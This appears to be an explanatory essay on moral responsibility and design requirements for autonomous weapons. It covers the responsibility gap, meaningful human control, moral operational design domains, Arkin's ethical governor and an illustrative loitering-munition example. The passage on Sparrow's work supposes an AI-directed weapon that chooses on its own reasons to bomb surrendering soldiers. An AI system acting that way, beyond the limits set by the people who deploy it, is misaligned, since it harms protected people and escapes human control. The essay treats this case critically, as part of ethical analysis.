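# Moral responsibility as a design requirement for autonomous weapons

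## Autonomous weapons and the question of who is responsible

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", though a torpedo or a small winged munition can also fit the definition. States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most of that discussion concerns law, but underlying it is the moral question of who is to blame when such a weapon kills civilians. Some philosophers have argued that it may be nobody. Much of the work on how to design these weapons is an attempt to show that this outcome can be avoided.

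### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does after activation, and it need not contain any artificial intelligence (Anews, November 2026). On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which states discuss these weapons under the treaty, agreed by consensus on a characterization that is also based on function. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that, without a human operator intervening, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses this text in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that watches over the law of war, had called the draft wording workable and urged states not to narrow it.

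The word "capable" matters a great deal in deciding which weapons count. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the Group's chair told delegates that only what a system can do matters, not its design purpose or primary function. A weapon with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if its makers considered that mode secondary.

The chair also distinguished weapons by who chooses the target. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon after it, they have chosen the target, and the weapon falls outside the characterization. If they specify only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and leave the weapon to determine which objects in that category to strike, it falls inside. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an American design of the second kind, a turbine-powered munition meant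 to search an area of 33 square miles for missile launchers, air defences and armour, and to choose among three warhead configurations when it found a target. An officer who launched it would know what kind of target it was going to hit and roughly where, but not which vehicle, at what moment, or who might be standing beside it.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if the aircraft is similar, because a pilot, perhaps thousands of miles away, watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. Software that only recommends targets is also excluded, since a person still has to approve the strike. Even then, responsibility can be unclear. Sparrow asks the reader to imagine a fighter pilot whose display turns raw radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot has seconds to act and no way to check the icons. If one of them is wrong, the pilot has formally made the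 decision but contributed very little to it. The definition therefore covers the weapons that states want to regulate, but it leaves out some systems that also make responsibility hard to assign.

The boundary of a single weapon is also less clear than it was. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of parts, whereas the final text requires only that the parts operate together. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a network in which one sensor captures the data, an analytical engine processes it and a weapon elsewhere uses the output, with the nodes changing roles as circumstances change. Nobody can necessarily say in advance which combination is "the weapon", or therefore list everyone who had a hand in it.

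The September text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, the final consensus version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years, through 2028, and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

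### What the user of a weapon must judge

Existing law already applies to these weapons. Three of its rules matter most for anyone who operates one.

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
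- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians, for instance by verifying the target, choosing a different weapon or hour, or calling the attack off.

A separate rule protects soldiers who have surrendered.

These rules place obligations on states and individuals but none on machines, a point that a March 2026 report by ThePrint connects with the call for new law. The rules use the verbs "expect," "anticipate," "verify" and "call off," each of which describes something a person knew, or could have done, before the harm. An officer who fires a rifle judges proportionality for one place at one moment. An officer who launches a munition to search for targets over 33 square miles has to judge it for every place the munition might strike during its flight, which is much harder to get right and much easier to do carelessly.

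A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Most accounts require that the person had some knowledge of what was happening and some control over it. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) describes these conditions as acting freely and knowingly, where "knowingly" includes what the person should have known. An officer who never bothered to learn how a weapon behaves therefore cannot plead ignorance. Blame also seems out of place if someone had no real alternative, or if the outcome would have been the same whatever they chose.

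### How the gap opens

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, and refers to a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. The paper hardly mentions weapons. Matthias starts from how people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines, using the operating manual, written or unwritten. The user is responsible for the results as long as the device behaves as its maker specified, and otherwise the maker is. If a man burns his house down with a sound candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manual transfers responsibility by giving the user control, since a user who knows what the device will do can decide what happens.

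Matthias traces in stages how programmers lose control over machines that learn. People write every line of a conventional program, so they can read it, find an error and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that are adjusted during training. Engineers cannot tell from those weights what the network has or hasn't learned, so they can only run test cases and observe the results. If the machine goes on learning in use, even those tests go out of date, because the machine is no longer the one they tested. Learning by trial and error also makes some mistakes unavoidable. Gradually, the machine's surroundings come to shape its behaviour more than its programmer does.

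The operator does not gain any of the control that the programmer loses. The operator often cannot supervise the machine at all, because it works too fast or has better information than any human nearby. No manual can list behaviour that the machine has not yet acquired. Blaming either person would therefore be unjust, since the programmer could not foresee the harm and the operator could not prevent it.

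Matthias gives the example of a bank of lifts that learns the traffic of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias is too quick to dismiss the reply that the failure rate was known. He argues that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people who use a device knowing how often it fails know something about the harm they are risking, even if they can't tell which case will go wrong, and we often blame people for taking reckless risks.

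His argument also applies most strongly to machines that keep learning after delivery. If engineers freeze a weapon's software before deployment, it stays the same as the version that was tested, though it may still be opaque and the battlefield may still differ from the test range. Royakkers and Olsthoorn separate the two kinds of weapon for this reason, and find it hard to see how anyone could have enough control over a lethal robot that keeps learning.

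### Programmer, commander, machine

Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society accepts the loss. Sparrow thinks killing in war is different. He argues that respect for an enemy requires at least that someone be responsible for the decision to kill them, and that grieving relatives have a claim to know who was responsible and why the person was killed. He regards isolated accidents as regrettable lapses from this standard, but thinks a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible violates it by its nature, as anti-personnel mines already do.

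Sparrow's test case is an airborne weapon, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that the weapon did not malfunction and that its orders were clear. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who acted on those reasons would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the weapon acts on them.

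If the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it despite the warning. If the weapon learns and makes choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility. Armies already hold that an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land wide and is responsible for the resulting deaths. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what happens but don't determine it.

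The remaining possibility is that the machine itself is responsible. Sparrow argues that to blame someone is to regard them as a candidate for punishment, and that punishment requires suffering that the rest of us could take seriously. Dismantling a robot would not satisfy a victim's family that justice had been done. If a machine's suffering did count, the machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would only put one person at risk instead of another.

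Sparrow compares the use of autonomous weapons to the use of child soldiers. A child soldier acts too independently for a commander to control, but understands too little to be blamed. An army can still hold the commander responsible for everything an autonomous weapon does, but Sparrow objects that this is unfair to the commander. He also thinks holding no one responsible is unfair to the people killed, so he concludes that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons at all.

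Less of this applies to existing weapons than the title suggests. The robot in the example understands its situation and acts on motives, possibly including revenge. The wording that states agreed in 2026 does not require a weapon like that, and Sparrow says that the systems of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Because a munition that matches shapes against a stored list makes no free choice, the case against blaming its commander has to rest on Matthias's ground, that the commander could not foresee or limit what the munition would do. Whether this is true may depend on the weapon. Some writers, including Schieman in *The Soldier's Share*, deny that there is a responsibility gap even for more sophisticated machines, because commanders already share responsibility for what their soldiers do.

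Sparrow also considers requiring a human to approve every lethal decision as a remedy. He grants that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but doubts that it would last. Combat may become too fast for a person to decide in time. Enemies can jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor. And once one country fields weapons that don't need approval, its rivals have a strong incentive to do the same. Anews reports that armed forces are building more autonomy into their systems, but that public information does not always establish how much a person was involved in a given attack, so it is hard to say how far this has gone.

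### Blame, liability and accountability

The discussion so far concerns moral responsibility, which differs from legal liability and accountability. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for payment under the law. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum, which is a body that can question, judge and impose consequences, such as a court, a parliament or an inspector. People don't usually distinguish the three in everyday speech, and often the same person does bear all of them.

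Moral blame, legal liability and the duty to explain what happened do not always go together. Royakkers and Olsthoorn recount that in October 2007 a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa fired five hundred high-explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. Suppose the cause was a hidden defect that no reasonable inspection would have found. Then nobody is morally to blame, but the manufacturer may still owe compensation if the law makes producers pay for defects without proof of fault. The officer in charge, though neither blameworthy nor liable, still has to explain to an inquiry why the soldiers were standing where they were. Matthias notes that one can also ask who was morally responsible for the stranded executive's losses even in a country whose law makes nobody pay.

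The distinction affects what would count as a remedy. Even if a parliament made manufacturers pay for every wrongful death and set up an inquiry after each one, there might still be no person who knew and controlled enough to deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) therefore treat Matthias's problem as a gap in culpability, one of four gaps that need separate treatment.

Designers who want people to remain responsible begin with the knowledge and control that blame requires. How engineers build a weapon partly determines whether an officer can foresee and limit what it will do.

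## How a moral condition becomes a design requirement

Engineers need to know which features of a weapon would help an officer foresee and limit what it does, because they can't build to an instruction such as "keep people responsible". *Designing for responsibility* (Harbers, Baar and Peeters, 2014) explains why those features matter. In the paper's account, the law holds the army that deploys a robot responsible for the robot's behaviour, not the designer, programmer or manufacturer. But an army can be legally responsible without being able to take moral responsibility.

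Most people would hold the person who fires a gun, not the gun or its manufacturer, responsible for the shot. Harbers and colleagues think the design of the gun supports this judgement. A weapon that may fire by accident makes it harder to act responsibly, and so does a decision-support system that its user can't understand. The law may treat the users of such systems like someone firing an ordinary gun, but they have less of the knowledge and control that would make blame fair. Harbers and colleagues therefore want armies to "design for responsibility", so that whoever is legally responsible for a robot can also be morally responsible for it.

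HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, accepts that self-learning weapons are less predictable than others, but holds that this leaves no gap in moral responsibility, even if it leaves a legal one. This view has some merit, since the reply to Matthias about reckless risks applies here too. Design would still matter, because an officer who understands the weapon can decide not to launch it, while blame for recklessness comes only after people have died.

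### Values, norms and requirements

Harbers and colleagues draw on value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed to bring moral deliberation into the early stages of design. It assumes that technology is not neutral and that values enter during design as well as use. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, argues that designers can apply the method to autonomous weapons. Defence may suit the method in one respect, because states already regulate how armed forces develop and buy equipment and could add moral requirements to those procedures.

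One tool for this is the value hierarchy, which Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. As Delft Design for Values (2018) describes it, engineers translate a value into norms and then the norms into design requirements. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, gives the example of user autonomy. One norm under that value is not to steer users' decisions. A requirement might then be that the software always shows the available options, with the pros and cons of each.

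A military example is a loitering munition, a small winged aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, and then dives into it. Suppose an officer sends one over a bounded area of farmland for 30 minutes to attack armoured vehicles. The engineers froze its software before delivery, so it doesn't learn in flight. The officer has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but the munition selects the particular vehicle, which makes it an autonomous weapon. If the value is that the officer should be morally responsible for whatever the munition strikes, a designer might write this hierarchy:

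| Norm | Design requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Before launch, the officer can foresee what the munition might strike. | The munition cannot launch without a boundary, an end time and a target type. The control station displays how often the munition mistook other vehicles for armour in tests on similar terrain. |
| The officer can stop the attack if circumstances change. | An abort command works until a stated number of seconds before impact. If the radio link fails, the munition abandons its search. |
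| The officer realises, at launch, that they are responsible for what follows. | To launch, the officer must confirm by name that they do not expect excessive civilian harm anywhere in the area during the 30 minutes. |

The steps between the layers are not deductive, as IoF2020 points out, and each row of the table contains choices that another designer could have made differently. A munition that abandons its search when the link fails preserves the officer's power to stop it, but an enemy can then defeat it with a jammer. Another team might start from the same value and let the munition continue inside the boundary until the 30 minutes are up, on the grounds that the officer knew at launch this could happen. The hierarchy doesn't settle which team is right, but it shows where they disagree and lets a reviewer ask which norm any requirement is meant to serve.

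Norms also vary with the operation, so an error rate that an officer could accept over empty fields might be unacceptable over a town. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* describes a gap between general principles of responsible AI and the norms that apply in a particular deployment, and proposes assessing each context separately instead of using one standard.

The table is also based on the normative assumption that responsibility requires foresight, the power to stop, and awareness of one's own role. To defend that assumption, a designer needs a theory of what kind of control makes people responsible.

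### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" was already a slogan in the weapons debate. It stood for the popular principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use force, and therefore morally responsible for them. But policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Having a person present was not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is no better placed than Sparrow's fighter pilot.

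The two philosophers looked for an account in the literature on free will. Some writers in that field hold that people are responsible only if they have a special power to act independently of the causes that influence them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the rival view, compatibilism, which holds that a person can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, provided the right kind of process led to it. If responsibility depended on a special human power, it might end automatically when a person handed a decision to a machine. Compatibilists can instead examine the whole process that led to the action, including the machine.

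John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the right kind of control "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the person's decision-making process must respond to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would act on it. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to help someone in the street but can't go outside does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own. The person must see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it. People acting under brainwashing do not meet this condition, but people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin do, because they chose a method they knew to be random and can't blame the coin.

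To apply these conditions to weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which a person decides and acts. They appeal to philosophers of mind who think that human decision-making extends beyond the brain. This is probably the boldest step in the derivation. The conditions need some adjustment because people have decades of familiarity with their own habits of thought, while an officer may first encounter the weapon on a training course, and strangers will have built it.

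Responsiveness to reasons becomes **tracking**, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target, and let M be the method that an officer uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these conditionals hold:

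- If P were false and the officer used M, M would not indicate that children were present.
- If P were true and the officer used M, M would indicate that children were present.

A good record is not enough to establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The munition might likewise pass its tests because every armoured vehicle on the range stood on bare earth, and then attack a combine harvester in a ploughed field. A probabilistic system can satisfy the conditionals without being perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

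The system must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the officer would hold fire after learning that a tank crew had climbed out with their hands up, the munition should hold fire too. A munition that recognises only the shapes of vehicles can't do that. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the robots of the time were likely to fail to track either reasons or facts. They concluded that a system that starts attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

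They think designers can change the surroundings as well as make the machine cleverer. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may remain under control if it drives in a lane that cyclists never enter. The nearest equivalent for the munition would be to restrict it to places and times where the officer has good reason to expect no civilians or surrendering soldiers.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count. They might be a legislator's or designer's rather than the operator's, and they need not be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They count this weapon as under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander wants. If control required good aims, war criminals could say that they had not been in control. Still, it sounds odd to say that a weapon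 tracks the relevant moral reasons when it ignores civilian lives.

Ownership of the decision process becomes a design requirement called **tracing**. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink. If someone else had tampered with the brakes, we would trace it to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to the people who design and use a system. At least one of these people must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects.

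The same person has to understand both the weapon's weaknesses and their own responsibility for its effects. Suppose a munition's programmers know that it confuses harvesters with tanks, but assume that checking targets is the officer's job. The officer accepts that job but hasn't had enough training to know about the weakness. Nobody involved both knows about the weakness and accepts responsibility for checking targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is a responsibility gap in cases like this, even though nobody intended to misuse the weapon.

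They use the same reasoning to reply to Roorda, who argued that commanders can keep control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, even if no operator takes part in the attack. They agree that a controller need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that commanders can in practice make all the judgements required. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require a general to assess these things without making the general able to do so. Tracing therefore requires training as well as good software. It also gives designers a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system will let them do what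 they ought to do.

### The four properties

Tracking and tracing still leave engineers to work out which human is the relevant one, how software should recognise a moral reason, and whether the machine has to detect if its operator understands it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to get closer to something engineers could build. The team of thirteen, which included van den Hoven, worked at Delft University of Technology in fields ranging from engineering and computer science to philosophy and ethnography.

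They used abductive thinking, which means reasoning from a desired result back to something that might produce it. In the version they took from the design theorist Kees Dorst, designers know what value they want and what principle should deliver it, but not yet what to make. Here the value was meaningful human control and the principle was tracking and tracing. The group brainstormed possible solutions, sorted them into themes and condensed the themes into four "actionable properties", meaning features that designers can specify, build towards and assess:

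- **Moral operational design domain:** the system has a stated set of situations in which it both can work and ought to be used, and it stays within them.
- **Compatible representations:** the people and the machine have compatible models of the task, the situation and each other's limits.
- **Ability and authority:** the people responsible for the system have the ability and authority to control it.
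- **Explicit links:** people can connect what the machine does to decisions by humans who were aware of their moral responsibility.

A deductive argument would show that any system that satisfies tracking and tracing must have these properties. Abduction supports only the weaker conclusion that systems with these properties would plausibly do better on both conditions. Another group might have sorted the same ideas into three properties, or six. The paper acknowledges that explicit links may demand more than the original tracing condition did, but includes them so that tracing is open to inspection. An officer could understand the munition thoroughly and accept responsibility for it even if nobody kept a log, but a log would help other people establish that the officer had done so.

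Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe that, from a design perspective, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree. The researchers expect any improvement in one to improve tracking or tracing, and they set no threshold. Deciding how much is enough would generally take a thorough qualitative study of the particular context, and the metrics and algorithms would differ from system to system.

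A reviewer could therefore use the list to reject a munition that has no limits on where it may search, but not to certify one that has some. A manufacturer could include a token amount of each property and truthfully say that none was missing. I also expect there are trade-offs that the paper doesn't explore.

Showing the officer more detail about each vehicle, for instance, might improve shared understanding but leave less time to intervene. According to the paper, meaningful human control also does not stop people from deliberately designing or using a system unethically.

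### From cars and hiring software to weapons

The idea of meaningful human control came from the weapons debate, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate their properties with two civilian systems. One is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, but its driver must watch constantly and take over when an alarm sounds. The other is software that scores job applicants' video interviews on facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and forwards only the applicants who reach the employer's threshold. Both can do serious harm, but weapons differ in ways that make the properties harder to achieve.

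Other road users don't usually try to deceive a self-driving car, but an enemy will hide tanks under farm sheeting, build decoys, jam the radio link and perhaps try to take over the munition's software. The error rate on the officer's display describes how the munition performed before anyone was trying to defeat it. That rate may be out of date as soon as the enemy learns how the munition recognises targets, even though the software has not changed.

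Harm also has to be judged differently. If an automated car kills someone, something has gone wrong, but if the munition kills a tank crew, it may have worked as intended. Designers therefore can't treat a low number of deaths as proof of good control. They have to ask whether the munition struck the right people and whether the harm to others was excessive. Stopping is also harder, because a car can often pull over, while a munition that abandons its search is still an armed aircraft that has to come down somewhere.

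Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend interviews and workshops to find out which moral reasons matter to the people a system affects. This is difficult when the design is secret. Boshuijzen-van Burken lists the classified design process as one threat to value sensitive design in defence, and public debate as one opportunity. An army has a legitimate reason for secrecy. If it published the exact conditions under which the munition attacks, the enemy would learn how to avoid it.

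Even without secrecy, many of the people at risk would have no say. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that pedestrians don't choose to deal with automated cars either. But pedestrians usually live under the same traffic authority as the driver and can complain to it. A farmer in the munition's search area may be a citizen of the country under attack. Boshuijzen-van Burken observes that the use of military technology rests on a mandate from states and their societies, and this farmer is not part of the society that gave it. The soldiers in the target vehicles also have moral claims, including the right to surrender, but designers won't consult them. Tracking requires deciding whose reasons are relevant, and for a weapon, the people with the most at stake will probably have no part in that decision.

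An established chain of command gives armed forces one advantage over private drivers. *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) combines control through military planning with control through engineering, and argues that on this view even "full" autonomy need not be a problem. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes a successor to meaningful human control based on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what they intend and leave them some freedom in how to achieve it. Robots would receive the commander's intent in a similar way and hold the equivalent of a rank to show which missions they are suitable for.

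The comparison with subordinates works better for organising a mission than for assigning blame. A human subordinate who kills prisoners bears much of the blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only humans can bear responsibility, so an officer who gives a munition as much freedom as a subordinate can't share the blame with it. This is a reason to give the munition much less freedom than a human subordinate.

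## Limits on where, when and against what the weapon may be used

The first of the four Delft properties, the moral operational design domain, defines in advance the situations in which a system may operate. For the munition, the officer would know from it before launch where, when and against what an attack could happen. The idea comes from automated driving, where a carmaker states an operational design domain for its driving software, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. The domain covers physical conditions, like road layout and obstacles, and how the car interacts with its driver and with pedestrians. The human driver is responsible outside the domain.

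Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think engineers treat this domain too much as a technical matter and mostly try to extend it. They add a second boundary, between what people ought and ought not to do with the system. A hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it on nails. The moral domain contains only the situations that fall inside both boundaries.

Injuring people is part of a weapon's purpose, so the second boundary has to separate acceptable targets, places and times from unacceptable ones. The loitering munition may be able to hit a tank parked beside a school, but nobody should send it there. Conversely, an officer may have good reason to stop a tank that is shelling a village, but if fog blocks the munition's camera, that attack is outside the domain too.

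A stated domain also helps to allocate blame, much like Matthias's operating manual. An officer who launches the munition outside its domain has knowingly taken a risk. If it fails inside the domain, the people who claimed it would work there owe an explanation. A driver can take the wheel when a car reaches the edge of its domain, but an officer may not even have a radio link to the munition. The definition of a munition's domain therefore has to cover what happens when the munition leaves it.

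### Defining the domain

Designers start by modelling the environment. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest an ontology, a structured list of the things in a place and the relations between them. In our farmland example, the things include tanks, lorries, combine harvesters, barns, tracks, crops and people. The relations are at least as important. Harvesters work in dry weather, tank crews may sleep beside their vehicles, and traffic on a farm track may be heavy on market day. The designers have to work out how each of these would affect the munition's behaviour.

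Designers then collect the moral reasons that bear on the weapon's use. The paper recommends interviews, workshops, and reviews of literature and past cases, with language software to help sort the answers. Where designers can't reach the people at risk, they could study past strikes or consult aid workers who know similar regions. These are weak substitutes, because an aid worker who can describe the risks to a farmer still can't accept them on the farmer's behalf.

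The reasons will conflict. An army might want the munition to search for an hour to find more targets, while farmers would want no search at all during the harvest. The paper calls for "inclusive specification and careful communication" in such cases, but gives no rule for settling them. The law settles some of them, since no gain in search time could justify attacking civilians deliberately. Where the law leaves more than one option, somebody still has to choose, and a reviewer can examine that choice more easily if the designers write down the reasons they rejected.

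### Enforcing the domain

A written domain has little value if the munition can operate outside it. A time limit is the simplest to enforce because it needs only a working clock. A geofence, a boundary that the software compares with the munition's position, works only if the munition can determine that position accurately. Jamming of satellite navigation is common in Ukraine, as UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes. A careful designer would draw the geofence some distance inside the true limit and program the munition to end its search if its position became too uncertain.

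A target list restricts the types of object that the munition may attack. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and to prohibit weapons that target people directly. A list is harder to enforce than a boundary or a deadline, because the software has to classify the objects it detects.

Aircraft engineers also use envelope protection, in which the flight controls block any command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. A munition's controls could similarly block a dive that would end within a set distance of a mapped building. Risk-based route planning, which engineers have developed for drones flying over populated areas, could keep the munition away from villages on its way to the search area.

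Moral limits are the hardest to enforce. One suggestion is a probabilistic guarantee, which shows that the rate of some bad outcome will probably stay below a chosen figure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that such guarantees may not hold in the real world. They expect moral limits to remain blurred, because people disagree about morals and not everything that matters can be measured. They therefore want humans, not the machine, to decide whether a system should ever go outside its limits.

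### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted software to enforce much more than limits on place and time. With funding from the US Army Research Office, he and his students at Georgia Tech built an "ethical governor", a separate module that intercepts lethal commands before they reach the weapon. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

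Its inputs are the proposed attack, the sensors' classification of the target with a measure of certainty, intelligence from a military network, and a set of rules. Some rules encode the laws of war, and changing them requires permission from two people. Others encode the rules of engagement for one mission. Before the mission starts, people also set how certain a classification must be. The governor then checks the attack in four steps:

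1. It turns the incoming data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It tests these statements against the prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If no rule requires the attack, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other harm, and checks whether that harm is acceptable.

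In symbols, an attack *a* goes ahead only if every prohibition *F(a)* is false, at least one obligation *O(a)* is true, and *H(a) ≤ L(n)*. *H(a)* is the estimated harm to civilians and their property, and *L(n)* is the most harm the designers allow for a target of military importance *n*, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prototype allowed no collateral damage for a target at level 1 and even a high level of damage for one at level 5. The output is the original attack, a modified attack or no attack. If the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible, and a companion program, the responsibility advisor, can use the written explanations attached to the rules.

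Arkin's group tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one trial, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose where to release a 500-pound bomb so that it would spare both buildings, although it might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the limits on harm were hypothetical.

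The governor depends on correct classifications, which Arkin's group called a major assumption of the research. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that even humans find it extremely hard to tell fighters without uniforms from civilians. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a proof that a program never carries out a plan it "knows" to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan available. But a program that has labelled a harvester as a tank can attack it without violating the proven property.

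*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticises the governor because it can only restrict attacks that other software proposes, and because it can't learn, so humans have to adjust it. The inability to learn seems to me an advantage here, because people can inspect fixed rules and find out who changed them, which is much harder with rules a machine has learned.

A more serious weakness is that the governor assesses each attack separately. It could approve ten strikes in a row, each causing a small amount of civilian damage, without adding up the total. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes this criticism of governors in general and proposes keeping a running measure of how far a machine's behaviour departs from acceptable conduct. The same paper describes newer governors that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit moral rules, but these would still need correct information about the target.

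Whether any army will use Arkin's version is uncertain. Communications of the ACM reported doubts about whether the US Defense Department ever would.

### A domain for the loitering munition

The example munition has no governor. A designer might write its domain as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

| Element | What the munition can do | When people ought to use it | What enforces the limit |
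| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | Hold its position to within 50 metres | Over farmland at least 500 metres from homes, schools and clinics | A geofence with a safety margin; the search ends if the position becomes uncertain |
| Time | Fly for 40 minutes | For up to 30 minutes, when staff expect nobody to be working in the fields | A clock for the 30 minutes; the officer for the choice of hour |
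| Target | Recognise armoured vehicles in daylight and clear air | Against enemy armour whose crew has not surrendered | A target list for the type; the officer for the risk of surrender |
| Surroundings | Detect 95% of armoured vehicles and mistake 2% of others for armour | Where recent surveillance shows armour and very little other traffic | The officer, using the surveillance |
| Radio link | Receive an abort command | Only while the officer can call off the attack | Software that ends the search if the link fails |
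| End of search | Fly to a chosen point and disarm its warhead | Where an empty disposal site is within reach | A route loaded before launch |

Software can enforce only part of this domain. It can keep the munition inside a rectangle of farmland for 30 minutes, but it can't establish that the fields are empty or that a tank crew still wants to fight. The officer has to judge those things before launch and watch for changes afterwards. If the officer has no recent surveillance, the munition is outside its domain even when every automatic check has passed.

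The designer also has to decide who may change the limits. One option is to lock the geofence and target list at launch, so that the officer can shrink the area or abort but can't extend the search in the excitement of a chase. This would sometimes let a real target escape. Another option is to borrow Arkin's requirement that two people give permission, which would make an extension possible but slower.

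### Why the mix of vehicles matters

The effect of a 2% error rate depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Suppose the munition examined 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 were armoured. It would correctly detect 95% of the 20, or 19. It would also mistake 2% of the other 980, or about 20, for armour, so about half of its detections would be wrong.

More generally, if *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are armoured, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

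share of detections that are right = *dp / (dp + f(1 − p))*

With *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, the answer is 49%. The munition has one warhead and would dive at the first vehicle it classified as armour. If it met the vehicles in random order, the officer would be about as likely to strike a civilian's tractor as a tank.

Narrowing the area can change this considerably, but only if it changes the mix of vehicles:

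| Search area | Vehicles | Armoured | Right detections | Wrong detections | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole district | 1,000 | 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Half the district, same mix | 500 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 49% |
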